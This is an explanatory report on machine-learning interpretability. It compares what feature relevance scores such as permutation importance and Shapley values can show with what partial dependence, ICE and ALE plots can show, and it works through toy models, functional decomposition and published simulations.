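# What plots of a machine-learning model can show that relevance scores cannot, and how the limits of human perception restrict them

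## What relevance scores and plots each report about a model

A machine-learning model is a function that takes the values of input variables, called features, and returns a prediction, such as the number of bicycles that people will rent in a given hour or the probability that a borrower will stop paying. *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation Plots*, a worked example in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, predicts bicycle rentals from eleven features: season, month, hour, weekday, holiday, working day, weather, temperature, felt temperature, humidity and wind speed. Even this model, which is small by current standards, is too large to draw in full on one sheet of paper.

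Some models are simple enough to read directly. Linear regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so the weights describe the whole model. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and neural networks of any useful size have no such short description. People who work with these models rely on explanations computed after training, and two of the main kinds are relevance scores and visual explanations. A relevance score is a single number that measures how much a feature contributed to a prediction or to the model's accuracy. A visual explanation is a graphic that shows how predictions vary with one or more features, or how a model arranges its data.

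Analysts have long used relevance scores and plots together. *Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001) introduced the partial dependence plot, which is still the standard plot of a feature's effect. Friedman scored the features by influence and drew curves for the highest-ranked ones.

### Relevance scores

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. The analyst measures a trained model's accuracy on a table of data, shuffles the feature's column so that each row receives another row's value, and measures the accuracy again. The feature's score is the drop in accuracy. Averaging the drops over several shuffles makes the score steadier.

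scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* works through a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes. On data held back from training, the model has an R² of 0.356 (R² is roughly the share of the variation in the outcome that the model accounts for). Shuffling a blood measurement labelled s5 lowers that figure by 0.204 on average over 30 shuffles, shuffling body mass index lowers it by 0.176, and shuffling blood pressure lowers it by 0.088. These numbers give a ranking. They do not tell the reader whether the predicted disease gets worse or better as body mass index rises, or whether the change is steady or sudden.

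The scores also describe only one particular model. A feature that hardly matters to a bad model may matter a lot to a good one. When two features carry nearly the same information, the model can still use one when the other is shuffled, so both may score low even though the information they share is important. In the same documentation, a model trained on breast cancer data with many such features gives scores that could be misread as showing that no feature is important.

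The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, usually explains a single prediction. If the features of one case are revealed one at a time, the best guess starts at the model's average prediction, and each new feature moves it up or down. The feature gets the credit for that move. The size of the move depends on which features were already known, so the Shapley value averages it over every order in which the features could be revealed. Unlike permutation importance, the Shapley value has a sign, so it can show that a low income pulled a particular applicant's prediction down.

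Eleven features can be ordered in 39,916,800 ways, so software usually has to approximate or take shortcuts. SHAP, the best-known tool, makes simplifying assumptions, including that the features are independent. In *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, a survey written largely for people in industry, Belle and Papantonis (2021) call this a strong assumption that can affect the quality of the values.

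### Partial dependence and interactions

Partial dependence answers a different question: what does the model predict on average when a chosen feature has a given value? To find the answer for a temperature of 25 degrees, the analyst writes 25 into the temperature column of every row, leaves all the other columns as they are, runs the model on the altered table and averages the predictions. She repeats this for other temperatures and joins the results into a curve. In symbols:

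`PD_S(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_C)]`

Here f is the model, S is the set of chosen features, x_S is the value at which the analyst holds them, and X_C is the remaining features, which vary as they do in the data. E is the average over that variation. Drawing a separate line for each row instead of averaging gives individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, whose mean is the partial dependence curve.

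Christoph Molnar, in the chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* of his online textbook, plots a partial dependence curve for a random forest that predicts daily bicycle rentals. Predicted rentals rise with temperature up to about 20 degrees, flatten, and fall slightly around 30. A single relevance score for temperature could not show this shape. But computing the curve involves setting a feature to the same value in every row, which can create cases that never occur. In Molnar's example of a model that uses height and weight, the average at a height of two metres may include people who weigh less than 50 kilograms.

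The set S can also contain two features. The scikit-learn user guide plots predicted rentals against temperature and humidity together. Above 20 degrees, mainly humidity affects the prediction, while in colder weather both features do. The effects of the two features therefore cannot simply be added together. An interaction is a joint effect like this one, in which the influence of one feature depends on the value of another. Its order is the number of features involved. A main effect is the part of a feature's influence that does not depend on any other feature.

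In a clearer example, Friedman modelled the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from eleven features, mostly the concentrations of other chemicals. Gallium and zirconium had much higher relevance scores than the other features. The plot of the two together also shows how they interact, which the scores do not. When either element is at its lowest level, the other has very little effect on the prediction, and as one increases, the effect of the other grows.

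The importance of interactions in a model varies a lot between datasets. Friedman could control which interactions his models used, because he built them by adding up small decision trees. A tree with two end points can use only one feature, so a model made of such trees has only main effects. Trees with three end points allow interactions between two features, and each extra end point raises that limit by one. For the garnets, models with only main effects were distinctly less accurate than those with larger trees. When he predicted the income of 9,409 shopping-mall customers from thirteen features, larger trees hardly helped, and the single-feature plots then described each feature's contribution completely. Interactions also matter for the bicycle data. In scikit-learn's worked example, the R² on test data falls from 0.62 to 0.38 when the developers prevent the same kind of model from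 using interactions.

An analyst can also measure an interaction with a number. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) uses partial dependence functions to build a statistic that is zero when two features do not interact in the model and grows with the strength of their interaction. The statistic scores a pair of features, so it falls outside the definition of a relevance score used here, which is one number per feature.

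### A picture of scores is still a set of scores

Some graphics only display relevance scores, so the contrast between scores and plots is not one between numbers and graphics. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy, 2018) mentions both variable importance plots and partial dependence plots as graphical displays. But an importance plot is normally a bar chart with one bar per feature, and the length of each bar is that feature's score. A two-column table would give the same information, though less conveniently.

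The heatmaps that researchers lay over photographs to explain an image classifier also give one score per feature, with each pixel as a feature. Belle and Papantonis describe some methods for neural networks that work backwards from the prediction to the input layer and give every input an importance score. Colouring each pixel by its score produces a heatmap that may contain many thousands of scores, but it does not show what the model would have predicted if two regions of the photograph had changed together.

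The important difference between graphics is the relation they display. A bar chart or a pixel heatmap shows the score of each feature, while a partial dependence plot shows how predictions vary with the values of a feature.

Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy convert a partial dependence curve into a relevance score by measuring how much the curve varies around its average, so a flat curve scores zero. The curve cannot be recovered from the score, because a rising line and a falling line of the same steepness get the same score. Molnar warns that this measure captures only a feature's main effect, and that a feature that works mainly through interactions can have a flat curve and still get a high permutation importance. A relevance score such as permutation importance can therefore include the effect of an interaction without showing that there is one.

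### Counting the variables in a plot

The literature uses "dimension" loosely, so this report counts the variables in a plot, including the prediction. A curve for one feature has two variables, a plot of two features has three, and a plot of three features would have four.

A flat page can show three variables because a mark's colour or size can represent a value, as well as its position. Each of these properties is called a visual channel. In scikit-learn's plot, horizontal and vertical position represent temperature and humidity, and colour represents the predicted number of rentals. Friedman lists other ways to show three variables, including contour lines, a mesh drawn in perspective and, where one of the features is a category, a row of small panels with one for each category.

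With this count the ceilings that different authors name turn out to be closer than they look:

| Source | Features in one partial dependence plot | Variables, with the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Molnar | two at most | three |
| scikit-learn | usually one or two | two or three |
| Islam and colleagues | one or two, "at best three" | two to four |
| Greenwell | typically one to three | two to four |

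The last two rows come from Islam, Eberle and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches*, and from Greenwell (2017), in *pdp*, a paper on software for drawing these plots. Islam and colleagues have a three-dimensional plot in mind for their third feature, but three features would take up all three axes, so the prediction would need colour or some other channel. They later put the practical limit at two features.

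All of these limits come from people having to look at the result, not from the formula. S can be a set of any size, and Molnar points out that one can still compute partial dependence for more than two features.

### Two claims about scores and plots

Belle and Papantonis sort explanations of opaque models into types, including simplified models, typical examples, relevance scores and visualizations, and compare what each offers. This section examines two of their judgements.

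Belle and Papantonis regard relevance scores as an indirect kind of explanation, because "they only indicate a feature's individual contribution, without providing information about feature interactions". In their table of strengths and weaknesses, they describe visualizations as easy to communicate to a non-technical audience but limited in how many features one can consider at once. Elsewhere in the survey, they attribute this limit to "our inability to grasp more than three dimensions".

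They also invent a case to show how the two types work in practice. Jane, a data scientist at a lender, has trained a random forest to assess loan applications. She uses SHAP to explain one decision, and her colleagues then ask at what salary the decision would have flipped if the rest of the application had stayed the same. She cannot tell from the SHAP scores, so she draws an ICE curve for this applicant's salary and a partial dependence curve for the average case. The example illustrates well why someone might want a plot, but it does not quite illustrate the first claim, because Jane is missing the shape of a single feature's effect, and she would be missing it even if the model had no interactions.

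Mathematics can settle whether one number per feature leaves out interactions. The claim that human perception limits what plots can show also needs evidence about people, and it combines at least two possible obstacles. Molnar names both the flat page or screen and our inability to imagine more than three dimensions. Colour, extra panels or a plot that the reader can manipulate might get around the flat page. If the obstacle is how much a person can hold in mind, though, these additions may only make the picture busier.

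The scikit-learn user guide gives the same reason as Belle and Papantonis, stating that the set of plotted features must be small, usually one or two, "due to the limits of human perception". For the same reason, the library supports only one feature at a time for ICE curves. Friedman wrote in 2001 that visualization works only for functions of few variables and that functions of more variables are harder to view, but he did not attribute this to human perception.

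Psychologists have run laboratory experiments on how many variables people can relate at once, but neither the user guide nor Belle and Papantonis cite any of these experiments when they state the limit. An analyst who cannot draw five features in one plot can draw several plots of one or two features each and try to combine them in her head. Szepannek (2019), in *How Much Can We See?*, knew of no research on to what extent people can do this with more than two partial dependence plots, and left the question open.

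### An example model

A very small model makes it possible to check both claims by hand. It has three features, x1, x2 and x3, and this formula:

`f = x1 + 3·x2·x3`

Each feature is uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, so every value in that range is equally likely. For x1 = 0.5, x2 = 1 and x3 = −1, the model predicts 0.5 − 3 = −2.5. The first term is a main effect and the second is an interaction of order two. The features are also independent, so fixing one while the others vary never produces an impossible case like the two-metre person who weighs less than 50 kilograms.

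## What the mathematics says scores and plots leave out

The formula of the example model, f = x1 + 3·x2·x3, separates the effect of x1 alone from the joint effect of x2 and x3. A random forest has no such formula, but statisticians can split almost any model into the same kinds of parts. This split, called a functional decomposition, shows exactly what a Shapley value and a partial dependence curve each include.

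### Splitting a model into effects

A functional decomposition writes the model as a constant, plus a main effect for each feature, plus an interaction for each pair, each triple and so on, up to one for all d features together:

`f(x) = f0 + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j) + ... + f_1...d(x_1, ..., x_d)`

A model with d features has 2^d components, one for each set of features, including the constant for the empty set. Three features give 8 components, and the bicycle model's eleven features give 2,048, though many of these may be zero.

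The formula alone does not determine the components. In the example model, adding 5·x2 to the main effect of x2 and subtracting it from the interaction of x2 and x3 leaves the sum equal to f. For independent features, a condition that goes back to Wassily Hoeffding's 1948 work makes the components unique. Each component except the constant must average to zero when any one of its features varies and the others stay fixed. The interaction then cannot contain −5·x2, because that term does not average to zero as x3 varies.

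The components are calculated by subtracting partial dependence functions from one another. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two features. The average prediction is 5. Fixing the first feature at a certain value raises the average to 10, and fixing the second instead lowers it to 3, so the main effects at those values are 5 and −2. Adding both main effects to the overall average gives 8, but the average with both features fixed is 12, so the interaction is 4.

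For f, the same subtraction gives x1 as the main effect of x1 and 3·x2·x3 as the interaction of x2 and x3. The other six components are zero. When features are independent, the variance of the predictions also splits into one part per component, as Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*. The main effect has a variance of 1/3 and the interaction has a variance of 1, so the interaction accounts for three quarters of the variance in the predictions.

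### What each explanation keeps

In the calculation of a Shapley value, a component averages to zero and adds nothing to the best guess until the last of its features becomes known. It then enters in full, and that last feature gets the credit. Over all possible orders, each feature in the set comes last equally often, so the features end up with equal shares:

`Shapley value of feature i = sum of f_S / |S| over all sets S that contain i`

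Here |S| is the number of features in the set S. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, recommend this formula to newcomers as more intuitive than the usual definition.

In the partial dependence of feature i, every component that involves another feature averages out:

`partial dependence of feature i = f0 + f_i`

A one-feature curve shows the feature's whole main effect but none of its interactions. A plot of two features also includes the interaction between them, since it shows f0 + f_i + f_j + f_ij. The Shapley value contains a share of every interaction that the feature takes part in, but adds them all into one number.

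### Two models with the same scores

At the point (1, 1, 1), f predicts 4. The main effect of x1 is 1 and the interaction is 3, which x2 and x3 share, so the Shapley values are 1, 1.5 and 1.5. Now take a second model:

`g = x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.5·x3`

This model has no interactions. At (1, 1, 1) it also predicts 4, and its Shapley values are also 1, 1.5 and 1.5. Someone who has only the prediction and the three scores cannot tell which of the two models produced them.

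The plots are different. The partial dependence curve of x2 is flat at zero for f, while for g it rises from −1.5 to 1.5. The flat curve could still mislead a reader into thinking that f ignores x2, but a plot of x2 and x3 together corrects this. These are the heights of the two surfaces at the corners:

| x2 | x3 | Surface for f | Surface for g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
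| −1 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 3 | −3 |

The surface for f is a saddle, high at two opposite corners and low at the other two. The surface for g is a tilted plane.

Scores from a second case would also distinguish the models. At (1, 1, −1), the score of x2 is −1.5 in f but still 1.5 in g. Since x2 has the same value in both cases, the change in its score in f must come from an interaction. With three features, it is easy to find the feature it interacts with, but when two loan applicants differ in twenty features, the change could come from any of them.

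Permutation importance has the same weakness. If the true outcomes equal f's predictions, shuffling x1 raises the mean squared error by 2/3, and shuffling x2 or x3 raises it by 2. The additive model x1 + √3·x2 + √3·x3, tested against its own predictions, gives the same three increases.

Splitting interactions equally can also distort the size of an effect. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) describes a feature whose slope is 3 in one region of the data and −3 in another. Shapley values assign half of this effect to the feature it interacts with, so curves based on them show slopes of 1.5 and −1.5 unless the analyst recalculates the values within each region.

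### A model whose plots are all flat

The next model has a single component, an interaction of order three:

`h = x1·x2·x3`

If the analyst fixes one or two of the features, the model's average prediction over the rest is zero. All three one-feature partial dependence curves and all three two-feature surfaces are therefore flat, as they would be for a model that always predicts zero. The Shapley values at (1, 1, 1) are 1/3 each, so here the scores, unlike the plots, show that the features matter. But the additive model (x1 + x2 + x3)/3 has the same scores at that point, so the scores do not show how the features affect the prediction.

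A product of k such features likewise makes every partial dependence plot of fewer than k features flat. A plot would need four variables to show h in full.

ICE curves show more than their average here. For x1 in h, each line has slope x2·x3, so the lines fan out on both sides of the flat average, which shows that x1 interacts with something. This pattern doesn't show how many features interact, because the ICE curves for x2 in f also fan out, and that interaction has only two features.

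Neither kind of explanation can be derived from the other. The models f and g have the same scores at (1, 1, 1) but different plots, while h and the constant zero have the same plots of up to two features but different scores. Shapley values include interactions but do not show which features interact, so Belle and Papantonis's statement that relevance scores indicate only a feature's individual contribution is not quite right for these scores.

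### The InstaSHAP theorems

Enouen and Liu prove a general theorem about this weakness. Suppose an analyst knows that a model belongs to some class and wants to use its Shapley values to decide between two hypotheses about it. She may start from one case, vary each feature in turn and record the scores along the way, which is more than most users of SHAP do. By the theorem, she can settle every such question from the scores if and only if no model in the class has interactions.

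If a model has no interactions between features, each feature's score is its main effect, so recording these scores as the features vary recovers the whole model except its constant.

The example model illustrates the other direction. If the analyst starts at (0, 0, 0) and varies one feature at a time, x2·x3 is always zero. The scores for f are then exactly those of a model that returns x1 and ignores the other two features, so she cannot tell from them whether f uses x2.

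The theorem depends on the assumption that the class also contains at least the models without interactions. For example, an analyst who already knows that the model has the form c·x2·x3 can calculate c from the scores at (1, 1, 1), because x2 and x3 each score c/2. The assumption is reasonable when nobody knows the model's structure, which is the usual reason for computing scores.

Enouen and Liu derive a practical check from the theorem. The analyst trains a purely additive model on the same data, and if it predicts about as well as the original, they regard Shapley values as generally trustworthy for that dataset. They tried this on three tasks:

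| Task and measure | Unrestricted network | Additive model | Model with some interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals, unexplained variation | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
| Tree cover, accuracy | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species in photographs, accuracy | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

On the bicycle data, the hour of the day interacts strongly with whether it is a working day. On the two tabular tasks, adding a limited set of interactions closed the gap with the network. On the bird images, the model still fell far short of the network even when it could combine small blocks of neighbouring image patches.

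The check is indirect. An additive model may do poorly only because it was badly trained, as Enouen and Liu concede about the bird example. Equal accuracy also proves little about the original model, since two equally accurate models can make different predictions. Comparing the models' predictions, which Enouen and Liu also suggest, is the better test.

### Scoring pairs and larger groups

One response is to score groups of features as well as single ones. Shapley interaction indices do this for every group up to a chosen size k. Fumagalli and colleagues explain that k = 1 gives the ordinary Shapley values and k = d gives every component of the decomposition. At k = 2, the scores for f at (1, 1, 1) are 1 for x1, 3 for the pair x2 and x3, and zero for everything else. For g, all the pairs score zero, so the scores now distinguish the two models.

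The same problem occurs with h, because its interaction involves more than two features. When k = 2, Faith-SHAP, one of these indices, gives each pair 1/2 and each single feature −1/6. Another, Shapley-Taylor, gives each pair 1/3 and each single feature zero. Both sets of scores suggest three pairwise interactions, but h has none. The second theorem of Enouen and Liu states that Faith-SHAP of order k can answer every question about a class of models if and only if none of them has interactions of more than k features.

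Raising k quickly increases the number of scores, and each prediction has its own set:

| Features | Single scores only | Up to pairs | Up to triples | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 11 | 11 | 66 | 231 | 2,047 |
| 30 | 30 | 465 | 4,525 | 1,073,741,823 |

Even a complete set of scores for one case does not show the form of an interaction. The function 3·x2³·x3³ has the same interaction score at (1, 1, 1) as 3·x2·x3, but its surface is nearly flat in the middle and steep near the corners. To see the difference, the analyst can compute the pair's score for many values of x2 and x3 and plot the results, which gives a plot of the component f_23. There are as many of these plots as there are scores. Covering the bicycle model up to pairs would take 11 curves and 55 surfaces, unless some statistic helps the analyst choose among them.

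Whether main effects are enough to describe a model depends on the model. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) decomposes models whose features are all categorical. For a model that sorts mushrooms into two classes using 22 features, main effects alone reproduced the predictions almost perfectly. For a neural network that classifies poker hands, main effects had an R² of only 0.003. The value of a poker hand depends on how its cards match, so a separate curve for each card shows almost nothing about the hand's value.

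### When features depend on each other

So far, the features have been independent. With dependent features, "averaging over the other features" can mean two things. Partial dependence averages over the whole dataset, whatever value the analyst has fixed, while a conditional average uses only cases that have that value. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) proves that every valid way of splitting a model into components corresponds to some such rule for removing features. The components change with the rule, but dividing each one equally among its features still gives a Shapley value, because *PDD-SHAP* (2022) points out that this holds for any decomposition.

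Suppose the example changes so that x3 is a copy of x2 in a random half of the rows, while the two are still independent in the other half. The model is still f, and its average prediction is now 0.5. The partial dependence curve of x2 stays flat at zero, because it averages over all values of x3 regardless of x2. The conditional curve is 1.5·x2², which is U-shaped, because in the copied rows x2·x3 equals x2², which is never negative.

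A third rule, which Charles Stone and Giles Hooker developed for dependent features, requires each interaction to be uncorrelated with every function of fewer of its features. Whatever separate functions of x2 and x3 can express then counts as a main effect. At (1, 1, 1), the three rules divide f as follows:

| Rule | Main effect of x2 | Main effect of x3 | Interaction | Shapley value of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
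| Partial dependence | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| Conditional average | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Stone and Hooker | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 1.25 |

The size of the interaction varies sevenfold, although the model and the data are the same in every row. The Shapley values agree here only because x2 and x3 play identical roles in f. They differ for a model that returns x1 and ignores x2, when both features are normally distributed with mean zero, variance one and a correlation of 0.5. Partial dependence then gives x2 a score of zero, while the conditional rule gives it 0.25·x2 because knowing x2 helps predict x1.

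Researchers disagree about which rule to use. Liu and colleagues prefer partial dependence, arguing that it can be useful to know how a model behaves even on cases unlike its training data. Enouen and Liu prefer the conditional rule because partial dependence puts too much weight on the model's algebra and too little on the statistics of the data. The choice seems to depend on the question. Someone checking whether a lender's model uses an applicant's postcode needs the postcode to score zero if the model ignores it. Someone studying which features carry information about loan default may want to count the postcode even then.

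The conditional rule also makes the meaning of "interaction" ambiguous. Under this rule, even x1 + x2 has an interaction component when the two features are correlated, because their contributions are partly redundant. Enouen and Liu distinguish this redundancy from synergy, where features contribute more together than separately, and show that Shapley values cannot separate the two. This weakens their accuracy check, because an additive model can match the original perfectly on correlated data while the conditional Shapley values still mix redundancy into each feature's score.

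Path-dependent TreeSHAP, a method for computing Shapley values in tree models, saves time by using the trees' internal layout, but this can introduce another error. Liu and colleagues prove that, when features are correlated, the method can produce different scores for two trees that make identical predictions, and that more data does not necessarily remove the error.

*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) makes the third rule more usable. It gives explicit building blocks for the rule's components when features are continuous, so an analyst only has to estimate their coefficients from data. For the components to be unique, its theorem requires the joint density of the features to stay between two positive limits over the whole box of possible values, which roughly means that every combination of values has to be possible. Molnar's heights and weights fail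 this condition. The copied rows in the example also fail it, because they all lie on one line, although a calculation by hand still gives a single answer there.

For categorical features, uniqueness requires every combination of values to occur, and real datasets rarely come close. The mushroom data allow about 10^14 combinations but contain 8,124 samples. In the extreme case, where two features are always equal, the same team notes that the choice of which one to credit is arbitrary, since both versions make the same predictions on every case that can occur. This affects plots as much as scores, because the analyst could draw the whole effect on either feature's curve and leave the other flat.

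Dependence between features can even hide their interaction from a score. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) compares two cases using scores for how well features predict an outcome. In the first, the outcome is X1 + X2 and the features are independent. In the second, the outcome is X1 + X2 + √6·X1·X2 and the features have a correlation of 0.5. In both cases, each feature alone explains half of the variance of the outcome and the two together explain all of it. The gain from the interaction in the second case exactly offsets the loss from redundancy, so any score or interaction index calculated from these shares is the same for both.

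To remedy this, they fit the best model that has no interactions between a feature and the rest, and treat whatever it misses as interaction. They can then split each importance score into what the feature contributes alone, through interactions, and through dependence on other features. In their house-price data, longitude and latitude are of limited use alone but predict well in combination with the other features. Proximity to the ocean is useful alone, but longitude and latitude can replace it.

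## What worked examples and simulations show about curves for one feature

The calculations for f, g and h used known formulas and distributions. An analyst usually has only a table of data and a trained model that she can run on any input. Partial dependence plots, ICE curves, ALE plots and SHAP dependence plots all use the model and the data to show one feature's effect. They differ in how much they average and in which artificial cases they run through the model. Simulations are a good way to test them, because researchers who generate the data know the true effect.

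### Partial dependence plots

Computing a partial dependence curve at K values of a feature takes K·n predictions for a table of n rows. Many programs space the K values evenly. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, advise against this because, when a feature has a few extreme values, an even grid places many points in the gap between those values and the rest of the data. They recommend using quantiles or a random sample of the observed values instead.

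In a typical example from *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest to predict heart disease in 1,189 patients from 11 features. One is ST depression, a change in the electrocardiogram during exercise that can indicate a poor blood supply to the heart. In the partial dependence plot, predicted risk rises gradually up to a depression of about 2 millimetres, then steeply, and levels off at about 0.7 beyond 3 millimetres. They did not hold back any test data, so the curve shows how the forest's predictions change with ST depression but may not match patients' actual risk.

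A partial dependence curve matches a feature's true effect only as well as the model does. Molnar and colleagues simulated an outcome with a curved effect and an interaction, and fitted three models to it. The linear model could only give straight lines. The random forest had fitted some of the noise in its training data, and its curves were ragged, especially at the ends of each feature's range. A support vector machine, also a flexible model, had low errors on both training and test data and came closest to the true curves. In another of their simulations, the feature had no effect on the outcome, but a forest trained on 100 rows could still produce a curve that was not flat. A single curve does not show how much of its shape is due to chance, so Molnar and colleagues suggest refitting the model several times and drawing all the curves.

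Sparse data cause a similar problem within one curve. In *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, Molnar finds that predicted bicycle rentals do not fall as wind speed increases from 25 to 35 kilometres per hour, although he would expect them to. Few days in the data were that windy, so the forest probably had too little to learn from. Small marks along the axis, one for each data point, show where data are sparse.

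Averaging can also hide an effect completely, even with plenty of data and a good model. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, generated 1,000 rows from this formula:

`Y = 0.2·X1 − 5·X2 + 10·X2·[X3 ≥ 0] + noise`

The square bracket equals 1 when X3 is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. All three features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The slope of X2 is therefore 5 in about half of the rows and −5 in the rest. Goldstein and colleagues trained a boosted tree model on the data and drew the partial dependence curve of X2. The opposite slopes cancelled, so the curve was nearly flat. The terms containing X2 account for about 89% of the variance of Y, but a reader would conclude from the curve that X2 hardly matters.

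### ICE curves

Goldstein and colleagues introduced ICE curves to deal with this problem. An ICE plot draws one line for each row instead of an average, and it requires the same K·n predictions as partial dependence. In the simulation, some of the lines for X2 rise and others fall, forming a large X. Molnar and colleagues found the same pattern when they fitted a random forest to data from a similar formula. They point out that averaging the rising and falling lines separately, as regional plots do, would be more informative than a single average.

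If a feature does not interact with any other feature in the model, its ICE lines all have the same shape and differ only in height. Goldstein and colleagues checked this with data from the formula Y = X1² + X2 + noise and a model that was free to include an interaction. The lines for X1 were all similar parabolas. A partial dependence curve cannot confirm that a model has no interactions, because parallel lines and crossing lines can have the same average.

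It is hard to judge whether lines are parallel when they start at very different heights. The centred ICE plot solves this by subtracting each line's value at a reference point x*, usually the lowest or highest observed value of the feature:

`centred ICE_i(x) = ICE_i(x) − ICE_i(x*)`

Here ICE_i(x) is the height of row i's line at x. All the centred lines meet at zero, and any later separation between them comes from an interaction. The derivative ICE plot shows the slope of each line instead of its height. The slopes coincide unless there are interactions, and a second curve of their standard deviation shows where in the feature's range they differ most. The software smooths each line before estimating its slope, so very sharp changes may look more gradual than they are.

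Goldstein and colleagues applied both variants to a random forest that predicts house prices in districts of Boston. The partial dependence curve for the age of the homes is almost flat, perhaps declining slightly. The centred lines show that greater age raises the predicted price in some districts and lowers it in others, with differences of up to about 14% of the range of prices. The derivative plot shows that age has almost no effect below about 60, but above that age the slopes are positive for some districts and negative for others.

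None of these plots shows which feature is responsible for the interaction. In the simulation, the lines for X2 cross, but the plot does not show that X3 determines their direction. The lines for X3 jump up or down near X3 = 0, and the derivative plot shows that almost all the variation lies between X3 = −0.025 and X3 = 0.025. An analyst can see from this where X3 interacts with another feature, but not that the other feature is X2.

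An analyst can look for the interacting feature by colouring each line according to that row's value for a second feature. For the Boston houses, Goldstein and colleagues chose the average number of rooms. Predicted prices rise with age in districts where homes have more rooms than the median, and fall with age in the others. But the analyst has to choose the second feature herself, and the bicycle model has ten candidates for each plot. If three features interact, colouring by any one of them may not separate the rising lines from the falling ones. In h = x1·x2·x3, the slope of a line for x1 is x2·x3, so colouring the lines by x2 leaves rising and falling lines in every colour.

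ICE lines can also differ because the model has fitted noise. Goldstein and colleagues modelled data from a clinical trial with 156 patients who received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. On average, the model predicted no difference between the treatments. For individual patients, the predicted difference ranged from −3 to +3 points on a depression scale, almost 20% of the range of observed scores. The model generally predicted better outcomes with therapy for married patients and with the drug for unmarried patients. With so few patients and 37 other features, such a pattern could have arisen by chance.

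To check, Goldstein and colleagues built a line-up. They simulated 19 datasets in which the treatment did not interact with anything, trained the same kind of model on each, and placed the real plot at random among the 19 simulated ones. A viewer who is guessing will pick the real plot one time in 20. The real plot from the depression trial was easy to identify. In a second line-up, about the effect of pH on the rating of white wines, another plot was easy to confuse with the real one, so they claim only modest evidence of an interaction.

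With many rows, the lines in an ICE plot cover one another, and Padmanabhan and colleagues advise against using one in this case because it becomes unreadable. In their plot, they draw one patient in red and the average in yellow, over grey lines for the other patients. Goldstein and colleagues draw lines for only a fraction of the 5,000 wines. Sampling makes the plot readable but may leave out a small subgroup with an unusual effect. If the subgroup makes up 1% of the rows, a random sample of 50 rows has about a 60% chance of including none of it.

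### Curves through empty regions

Partial dependence and ICE both vary the feature across its whole range for every row. When features depend on each other, this produces combinations of values that were not in the training data. The model's predictions for those combinations are extrapolations and can be badly wrong.

Marking each ICE line with a dot at the row's real value makes the problem visible. Goldstein and colleagues simulated data with no rows in which X1 and X2 are both positive. The ICE lines for rows with positive X2 still rose when X1 became positive, but those stretches had no dots. In the wine data, the predicted rating for many low-alcohol wines falls as pH increases and then rises again, but there are no dots where it rises.

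In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) used a simulation to test how correlated features distort partial dependence curves. He generated 200 rows close to the line x1 = x2, set the outcome to x1 + x2², and fitted a decision tree with 100 end points. The partial dependence curve of x1 was much too high for small values of x1, because it included combinations of a small x1 and a large x2, where there were no data and the tree's predictions were far too high. He then added noise to the outcome and trained neural networks on 50 fresh datasets. The networks explained about 97% of the variance on held-back data, but in many runs their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

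High accuracy on real cases therefore does not guarantee a reliable curve. *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (Grömping, 2020) also illustrates this with two random forests, trained on data where two features have a correlation of −0.9. Both have an R² of 95.3% on the training data. Over a full grid of feature combinations, including those that hardly ever occur, their mean squared errors are 336 and 133, while a linear model of the correct form has an error of 0.04. An analyst could not have determined from the training data which forest to trust outside the region those data cover.

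When one feature is an exact copy of another, even a linear model gives a misleading curve. In Kronseder's simulations in *PDP and Correlated Features*, the curve for the first copy showed the combined effect of both, and the curve for the second showed no proper effect. When the two features had a correlation of 0.9 instead, the linear model's curves were correct. Kronseder also trained several models on the bicycle data, using temperature, felt temperature or both. The two features gave nearly the same curve when each was used alone. When the models used both, each curve was flatter, and neither seemed to show the full effect of temperature.

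Someone who wants to hide a model's discriminatory behaviour can also manipulate its partial dependence plots.

### ALE plots

Apley proposed accumulated local effects, or ALE, to avoid extrapolation. A later version of his paper, with Jingyu Zhu, appeared in a statistics journal in 2020. To estimate an ALE curve, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Divide the feature's range into K intervals with about the same number of rows in each.
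2. For every row in an interval, predict the outcome with the feature at the upper end of the interval and at the lower end, leave the row's other features alone, and take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, and shift the finished curve so that its mean over the data is zero.

For a smooth model, the same calculation can be written as an integral from the lowest value of the feature up to x:

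`ALE(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x1 | x1 = z] dz − constant`

Each row moves only within its own interval, so the model never has to predict a case very different from a real one.

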